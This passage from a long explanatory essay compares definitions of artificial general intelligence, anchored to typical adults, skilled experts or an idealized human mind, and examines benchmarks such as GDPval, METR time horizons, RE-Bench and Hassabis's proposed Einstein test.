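The result also depends on how many abilities researchers divide cognition into. For *n* abilities, the same derivation gives a pass rate of 1 in (*n* + 1), so using 50 abilities instead of 10, with the same correlation, would lower the rate from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

Legg's proposed test is stricter still. An AI would attempt perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it would fail if it fell short of that performance on any of them. If it passed, a team with full access to its inner workings would have a month or two to find something people can typically do that it can't. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and 99% of people can do each one. If failures were independent, only about one person in 23,000 would pass them all. In reality, failures cluster in the same people, so more would pass. But few people would get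 through two months of questioning by a team looking for one ordinary thing they can't do. Nearly everyone would therefore fail the test, although Legg didn't want a bar that many people would fail.

One reason to be stricter with machines than with people is that a person who is bad at reading maps can ask a colleague, but every copy of an AI model has the same weakness. Failing a system for any single weakness therefore makes sense when it has to work alone, but this doesn't test whether the system resembles a typical adult.

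If the ten abilities correlate at 0.5, the bar would have to be lowered to roughly the 14th percentile in each ability for half of people to pass. A typical person's weakest ability is near that level, so an AI could have a weakness of that size and still have an ordinary human profile.

### Averaging, geometric means and minimum scores

Averaging the ten scores also lets ordinary people pass. In the model above, half of people would pass if the pass mark were the median average, whatever the correlation between scores. But a high score in one ability can hide a serious gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

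Such gaps are less common in people because those who do well at one task tend to do well at others. AI systems are more jagged, meaning they fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares averaging with stricter rules. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so low scores pull it down more than they would an average. A minimum rule counts only the lowest score. This is how GPT-5 does under each rule, and how it would do if its score for storing memories rose from zero to 30% and nothing else changed:

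| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

One modest improvement barely changes the average but raises the geometric mean from zero to more than half. The two stricter rules also give GPT-4 zero, so they would have shown none of the progress between the two models.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because the formula replaces a zero score with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% instead would raise the result to about 39%. Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of rules from lenient to strict and gives GPT-5 24%, but it depends partly on the same arbitrary number.

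A better way to compare an AI with a typical adult is to average its scores across abilities and also require a minimum level in each one. The average allows for ordinary strengths and weaknesses, and the minimum catches gaps that would be very unusual in a person.

### Is the bar too low?

One commenter on the LessWrong post reversed its title, arguing that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter said that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack, and that an AI with only ordinary problem-solving ability has little to do with the dangers people associate with AGI. The author replied that warnings about human extinction usually concern superintelligence, which already has its own name.

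The reader is right about scientific discovery, but people of ordinary ability do most of the world's work, and a machine that could do it would matter enormously. A better objection is that AI could become powerful or dangerous before it matches a typical adult in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic and one that could carry out AI research without people.

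This also weakens the post's claim that a modest definition makes progress easier to see. AI has solved open mathematics problems, but nobody has yet shown that it matches typical adults across all ten faculties. If AGI requires both a good memory and ordinary visual reasoning, people can still say "it's not AGI" about a system that lacks either one, even if it outperforms every mathematician. Legg expects AI to reach professional level or beyond in some areas while it still falls short of ordinary people in others. "Minimal" AGI may therefore arrive after many achievements that are more impressive.

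### Has "AGI" always meant something stronger?

The same LessWrong reader objected that people who have read for years that AGI could kill everyone will assume the word refers to something with that power. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, likewise says that people often use the term interchangeably with "superintelligence" and that it brings to mind fictional robots such as C-3PO. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

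In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on fixed tests can't establish such competence.

AGI was supposed to cope with the unfamiliar, but this doesn't require a higher standard than the typical adult. Typical adults also cope with unfamiliar situations, so researchers could keep them as the standard and use new tasks. The 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments and sets no human level. Legg says he first suggested "AGI" as the name of a field of study. It needed a definition only later, when people began asking when AGI would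 arrive.

Gary Marcus made a similar charge against Legg in 2023. Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and said that wanting a standard most humans would fail only showed how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that this was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven, and that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic.

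Marcus also cited his own 2022 definition, which was uncontroversial at the time. It called for a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of human intelligence. But this definition doesn't specify which humans either, so it doesn't establish that Legg lowered an agreed standard. Marcus's calculator example, like his later remark about the Tower of Hanoi, compares AI with a conventional program instead of a person.

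Marcus's point about reliability is stronger. Several of his examples of what AI couldn't do in 2023 were things ordinary people can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the rules of a game from brief instructions. These are reasons to test AI thoroughly against the typical-adult standard rather than replace the standard. In 2025, Marcus co-authored the "well-educated adult" definition with Hendrycks and others.

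### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story raised another objection to Chen and colleagues' definition. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Story argued that if people set the standard, it is odd to exclude tasks that involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could answer this by saying in advance which human tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues do so by leaving out motor skills, while Burnell and colleagues include them.

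Tim Maudlin's objection is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge AI the same way. Maudlin replied that a big enough table of prepared answers could produce the right behaviour without any intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, which is relevant evidence.

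Maudlin's point about the nature of intelligence also matters for testing. A few tests can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities correlate, so someone who does well on ten tests will probably do reasonably well on an eleventh. A jagged AI with the same ten scores may fail the eleventh completely. Matching the typical adult's scores is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in an AI than in a person, and an AI needs many more tests.

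### A typical adult with training

Another LessWrong reader thought the untrained median was too low a standard. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so a system could match the median without being able to play. The reader suggested comparing AI with a median person who has had a month of training in each task, which for chess might mean the level of a casual player. The post's author accepted the idea and proposed giving the AI the same training if it needed it.

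Allowing training before the test is an improvement, because an untrained person's score partly reflects what they happen to have learned, and AI models have already studied an enormous amount of text. Training also puts more weight on learning, which another reader, citing the researcher Steve Byrnes, considered the essence of AGI: "not knowing how to do something, and then being able to figure it out". GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories, would have done badly at anything that took weeks to learn.

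The proposal would be expensive, because researchers would have to train a representative group of people for a month on each task. They would also have to justify choosing a month. That is enough time to learn casual chess but far too short for medicine, which Altman's co-worker is supposed to be able to learn.

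## Should AGI mean matching experts?

The case for the expert anchor is that people who do a job for a living have trained for it, so an AI has to match them before it can take over the job. A hospital that wanted an AI to plan operations would compare it with surgeons rather than untrained adults, and a month of training would not make anyone a surgeon. Typical adults would score close to zero at most skilled work, which makes them a poor baseline.

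### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. "General" systems have to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are the levels above zero (no AI), with the examples given in 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
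| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

A general system must reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly across tasks.

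The word "skilled", which limits each comparison to people who have the skill in question, makes these levels much more demanding than the percentiles suggest. Suppose a share *s* of adults have a skill, and all of them outperform everyone who lacks it. Someone who beats a share *p* of the skilled group then beats a share 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults:

| Share of adults with the skill | Median skilled adult's rank among all adults | 90th-percentile skilled adult's rank among all adults |
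|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55th percentile | 91st percentile |
| 10% | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
| 1% | 99.5th percentile | 99.9th percentile |

"Competent" performance is close to the typical adult's for a common skill such as reading, but for a skill that one adult in a hundred has, it means outperforming 99.5% of adults.

What "Competent" means also depends on who counts as skilled. Anyone who knows the rules can play chess, so the median player is weak, but surgeons train for years. An AI could therefore be Competent at chess while playing quite badly, whereas reaching that level in surgery would be a remarkable achievement. Morris and colleagues think their Competent level fits many earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, but a machine that did only what people can typically do would fall far short of the median surgeon.

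The standard can also rise as experts adopt new tools. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, the right baseline today for an AI that writes software is a human programmer who uses AI.

### OpenAI's definition

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention experts, but most people who do economically valuable work have training or experience in it. An AI would not outperform humans at legal work in any useful sense just by writing better contracts than a typical adult.

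The definition is otherwise vague. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of different tasks. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the median worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues place the definition at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, but a system that beat the median worker in most jobs would also satisfy a literal reading. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

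*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers took nine large sectors of the US economy and picked the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This choice is practical, but it leaves out manual work, so even a perfect score would not establish that an AI outperforms people at most paid work.

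The definition may matter less to OpenAI than it once did. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

### A standard that no individual meets

The composition problem is that a series of ordinary expert standards adds up to one that no human meets. Suppose an AI drafts contracts as well as the median lawyer, plans operations as well as the median surgeon and writes software as well as the median programmer. Hardly anyone alive could match all three. GDPval's experts had an average of 14 years' experience. One person would need 616 years to get that much in all 44 occupations, and 176 years to reach the benchmark's minimum of four years in each.

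One reply is that machines should be compared with a whole workforce rather than one person. Specialists divide an economy's work among themselves, so finding out whether machines could do that work means comparing them with all of those specialists. A company can also run many copies of one model and give each a different job, so no single copy has to do more than one.

The objection to requiring AGI to match experts in every field is that no human can do this, so the standard is no longer "human-level". A system that met it might not be generally intelligent either. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that joins many specialized programs into one system. MIRI would not call it generally intelligent, because it might be unable to apply what it had learned in one area to another. A kludge with a separate program for every occupation could match the workforce at today's jobs and still fail at a new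 one.

Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. Comparing AI with the workforce is better for predicting what it will do to jobs, while comparing it with an individual is better for judging whether it has the kind of general ability people have. A system that passed the workforce test would be more accurately described as "expert-level in most occupations" than as "human-level". It still would not equal an economy, since much of what an economy produces depends on people working together. GDPval leaves out tasks that require people to communicate with each other.

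### GDPval: comparing an AI's work with a professional's

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and recognition. Their former employers included Boeing, Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished piece of work. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

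Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, both unlabeled, for 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because Grok's work occasionally included its name.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so parity can be well above 50%. For example, if two equally good workers tied 20% of the time, each would equal or beat the other in 60% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, while GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier, won 12.5%. All these models are now more than a year old and well behind the current ones.

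The comparison set a high standard for the AI, because the human work came from experienced professionals who had designed the tasks themselves. But the AI also received unusually complete instructions, which made the tasks easier. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. It struggled to work out the missing context, which people in many jobs normally have to do.

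A model can also be useful well before it matches an expert. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and checking a model's work took 109. Suppose a professional tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The model saves time if it succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks (109 ÷ 404), ignoring the few minutes it takes to run. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 made professionals about 12% faster this way, while GPT-4o slowed them down.

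### How METR turns human time into a score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this the AI's 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, and when it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than they are.

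The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took people from about a second to 30 hours. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, that means multiplying their times and taking the square root, so one hour and four hours give two hours. It then fits a curve to each AI's results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

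1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β^),

where β is a number fitted for each AI that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

That 50% is an average over tasks that vary greatly in difficulty for an AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

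### What happens when the experts fail?

People often failed METR's tasks too. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded (51%), compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the very short ones. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people failed because they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time.

METR leaves these failed attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes. Suppose four professionals try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR would call this a two-hour task. An AI that succeeded half the time would match the group's success rate, but its result would count as "50% reliability on a two-hour task", which sounds as if people always succeed.

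Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter, which tends to understate what the AI can do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. The choice therefore matters when comparing an AI with experts today, but has little effect on the estimated rate of progress.

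*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the reliability of AI and people by finding the longest tasks on which an AI succeeds more often than the people METR timed. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and suggested that AI would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. This is a fairer test of whether AI matches people because it holds both to the same standard. However, a contractor who gives up on a long task may just have run out of patience, so the human success rate is probably lower than it would be in a real job.

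### The latest time horizons

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

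The gap between these two figures implies that the fitted curve has a slope, β, of about 0.58, which gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 20-hour task. Because the same β applies to short and long tasks, the 80% horizon also depends on how the model does on long ones. METR (2026) notes that an AI that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon even if it hasn't become worse at short ones. This may be part of the reason the model's 80% horizon is only 27 minutes.

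By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. In May, it warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It also had little human data on long tasks. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Most human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a week" is partly an expert's guess about how long other experts would need.

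METR also tested models' judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, but the results suggest that models can match experts on work a computer can check without matching them on work that needs an expert's opinion.

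The most recent comparison at 80% reliability comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

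Some of this gap may come from the choice of expert. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's code. AI performance fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If OpenAI and Google measured task length by how long their own staff would take, a difference of this size could explain much, but not all, of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps.

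Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

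### RE-Bench: eight hours of research engineering

RE-Bench, one of the task sets in METR's study, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. Scores are continuous, so a solution can keep improving for as long as someone works on it. Wijk and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024 and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts made measurable progress in 82% of the attempts, but matched or beat the designers' strong reference solutions in only 24%.

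With two hours, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts gained more from extra time, so the claim that those agents had reached "expert level" was true only for short jobs.

When METR calculates time horizons, it counts an AI's attempt at one of these problems as a success if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Unless a few very high or low scores distort that average, about half of those experts would fail by this standard. An AI that passed half the time would then perform about as well as a typical expert.

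### How wide is the expert range?

Experts also disagree about what good work looks like. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. To see what this implies, ignore ties and suppose that one piece of work is really better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71,

which gives a *q* of about 82%. A model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of comparisons through grading errors. GPT-4o won fewer than that, so graders are presumably more reliable when the difference is large.

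Experts also disagreed about some of the recorded failures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of the ratings, these experts judged the model's version better. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the professional's in most of the rest.

Grader error affects how GDPval results translate into DeepMind's levels. If graders always picked the better work, an AI's win rate against randomly chosen experts would equal the share of experts it outperformed, and a 90% win rate would put it at the Expert level. If graders are right 82% of the time, an AI that outperformed 90% of experts would win only about 76% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18), and one that outperformed every expert would win 82%. A model could therefore be far better than the median professional and have a win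 rate that looks only moderately good.

METR's timings vary widely too. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the recorded times were all off by the typical difference between two skilled people, AI horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The contractors' and maintainers' times differed by even more, mainly because the maintainers already knew the code.

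Familiarity with the work may also help explain a result from Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. This is compatible with METR's working-week estimate, because METR's standard is closer to what a skilled contractor could do on their first day, while Epoch AI's employees know what their colleagues want and how the organization works. A company choosing between an AI and a new contractor should use METR's standard, and one considering replacing experienced staff should use Epoch AI's.

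## Should AGI mean matching the best that a human mind could do?

Researchers can recruit typical adults and experts for a test, but not an idealized human, so they have to infer its abilities from what people have done across history or from a theory of intelligence. Every actual person falls short of this standard, so it breaks the rule that a definition of AGI shouldn't exclude the people it is modelled on. Its supporters accept this because they want to know whether a machine has everything that makes human minds general, and they think the achievements of a few exceptional people are the best evidence of what that includes.

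### Three idealized humans

"The best that a human mind could do" can mean the combined abilities of the best person in every field. An AI would then have to match the world chess champion, the finest surgeon and the leading chemist. This standard depends on existing records, so it rises whenever somebody breaks one.

"The best that a human mind could do" can also mean what a single mind could do with unlimited time and training. MIRI relied on something like this when it defended Nilsson's employment test by imagining a lifetime of study for each exam. Nobody knows how well such a mind would perform. An ordinary person with 500 years to practise chess might become a grandmaster or might stop improving after ten years, and no experiment can show which.

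The standard can also mean matching the range of things that human brains have already done. People have invented calculus and composed *The Magic Flute*, so a human brain is capable of each. An AI would have to show the same kinds of ability, but not necessarily be the best in every field.

| Idealized human | What an AI would have to do in chess | What sets the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in every field, combined | Match the world champion | Current records |
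| One mind with unlimited training | Match an ordinary person after centuries of practice | Nothing anyone can observe |
| Everything human brains have done | Learn to play at the highest level, and invent a game as good as chess | History |

### The brain as an existence proof

In the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as his standard because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent science and build computers. He thinks we won't know that a machine is fully general until it can match everything we know the brain's architecture can do.

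Hassabis means "all" literally. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* (January 2026) that an AGI would have to be able to produce new theories of physics and new genres of art, and control a body as well as elite athletes do. Kantrowitz suggested that people would call such a system superintelligent. "Of course not, because the individual humans could," Hassabis replied. He reserves "superintelligent" for things no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. Legg's "full AGI" is similarly demanding.

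The existence proof works for each achievement separately. Einstein shows that a human brain can invent general relativity, and Mozart shows that one can write great operas, but neither shows that one brain could do both. Hassabis says that any finite system has to specialize because its time, memory and information are limited. If that is the only reason people specialize, one mind with unlimited training could do everything, but nobody has shown that it could.

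The comparison is also uneven, because the brain's architecture achieved all this through billions of separate brains, each with its own upbringing. The AI equivalent would be one design that developers could train separately for each field. A single trained system that did everything would be doing more than any brain has done. That may be reasonable to want from a "general" machine, but the existence proof doesn't show that it's possible.

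### The Einstein test

Hassabis's best-known test is whether an AI can come up with a new theory, which he considers the hardest part of his definition. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge from before a great discovery and see whether it could make that discovery. In the conversation with Manyika, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," Hassabis says. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he gave the cutoff as 1911 and said that an AI that succeeded "would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

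Another version has a 1901 cutoff. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, gives the target as special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, adds Einstein's other 1905 work, including his explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

The two versions test different things. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and his 1907 insight that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. An AI with a 1911 cutoff would start with both, but it would still have to realize that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations. An AI with a 1901 cutoff would have none of Einstein's work on relativity to build on.

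Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld's *The Einstein Test* had already proposed a test with the same name in January 2025, but as a test of superintelligence. The same success could therefore count as AGI under one proposal and superintelligence under the other.

### Almost every physicist failed

By 1901, physicists already had one of the main clues to special relativity. They believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, but when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887, they found nothing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether and assumed something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

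An AI that failed the 1901 test would therefore have done as well as nearly every physicist of the time, including some brilliant ones. Suppose a thousand physicists had a fair chance of finding special relativity and one did. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which is too wide to be very useful as a human baseline. Even this estimate probably overstates how often people succeed, because Hassabis chose a discovery he knew somebody had made.

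A single success by an AI would be hard to interpret too. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Allowing that many attempts would be fair in a comparison with the whole profession, since many people worked on the problem too. But the AI would have to pick out the right theory from its thousand answers itself, because examiners who did this for it would be doing part of the work.

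Hassabis also wants several clear examples of invention, such as inventing a game as elegant as Go, before a system is even a candidate for AGI. He then wants exhaustive testing for gaps.

### Who decides whether it's a discovery?

Lorentz's theory, in its finished form, makes the same measurable predictions as special relativity. If an AI produced Lorentz's theory, an examiner who checked only the predictions would pass the AI, while one who looked for Einstein's new understanding of time would fail it. Examiners also know the expected answer, so they may read it into a vague response.

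Judging a new discovery is harder still. In 1913, eight years after Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets, Max Planck and three other leading physicists recommended him for the Prussian Academy of Sciences but excused the idea as a speculation that had missed its target. The idea was correct, and Einstein later won the Nobel Prize for the law of the photoelectric effect, which he had derived from it.

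### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 54 billion tokens of training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest such model in April 2026, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

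The most direct attempt at the Einstein test used a model called Machina Mirabilis. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarizes a *Nature* report on it. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the model on text from before 1900, then described observations such as the photoelectric effect and asked it to explain them. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it usually failed, imitating the language of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

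Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about the lift, which was a very large hint because imagining the lift was arguably the most creative step towards general relativity. The model mostly failed even with this hint, so its results don't show whether a stronger reasoner could have succeeded without it.

All these models are much weaker than current ones. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. Much of talkie's text also comes from error-filled scans. In the team's experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Levine and his co-authors estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to run the Einstein test on a model as strong as today's will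 have to find a way to train it on far less text than today's models use.

Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents have the wrong date. Modern scanning software can also insert later facts as it transcribes a page. Although the team filtered the training text, talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The team also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which could have introduced other modern ideas. If such a model did come up with relativity, researchers would first need to check whether the theory was in its training data.

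### Do AI's mathematical results meet the demand?

Mathematics offers better evidence about current models, because an open problem has no published solution to leak. 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had produced a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about half a century. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

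This doesn't meet Hassabis's standard. He considers coming up with an important conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, much harder than solving one, and people posed both of the problems above. In January he had dismissed AI's progress on Erdős's open questions, saying it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve".

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a reason to expect this limit. Induction finds a pattern in many examples, and deduction works out what follows from given premises. Abduction invents a new explanation, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for it. Einstein had very little data to generalize from when he developed general relativity, so induction can't explain how he arrived at its premises. Deduction can't explain this either, because it has to start from premises.

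This explains well why the discovery was hard, but it doesn't establish that language models can't make such a discovery. Zahavy's argument is about how models learn, and a system that learns by finding patterns might still learn how people invent explanations. One experiment does support him. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model produced a different wrong law for each system.

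In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, but he added that the work still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein's leap. On this evidence, AI has met part of the spirit of Hassabis's demand. It can create new concepts to solve a problem, but these results don't show it choosing a problem that changes a field.

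In January 2026, Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October, he expected it within two to three years (about 2028 or 2029) and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He still defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is one of the strictest definitions in use.

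### Chollet's alternative: learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet's definition sets the standard by how people learn instead of what they have achieved. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, he argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, an AGI could learn any skill a person can, with no more practice than a person needs.

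In simplified form, a system's intelligence on one task is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game that is equally difficult for both. Each starts with 10 units of knowledge, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. Their totals are 20 and 1,000, so the first scores 50 times as high. The full definition averages this over tasks and ways of teaching them.

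No individual could learn every human skill in one lifetime, so this standard still describes an idealized human. But it is much easier to test than Hassabis's version, because researchers can give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and compare how quickly they learn. An AI wouldn't have to make a discovery like relativity, and repeating memorized knowledge would earn it little credit.

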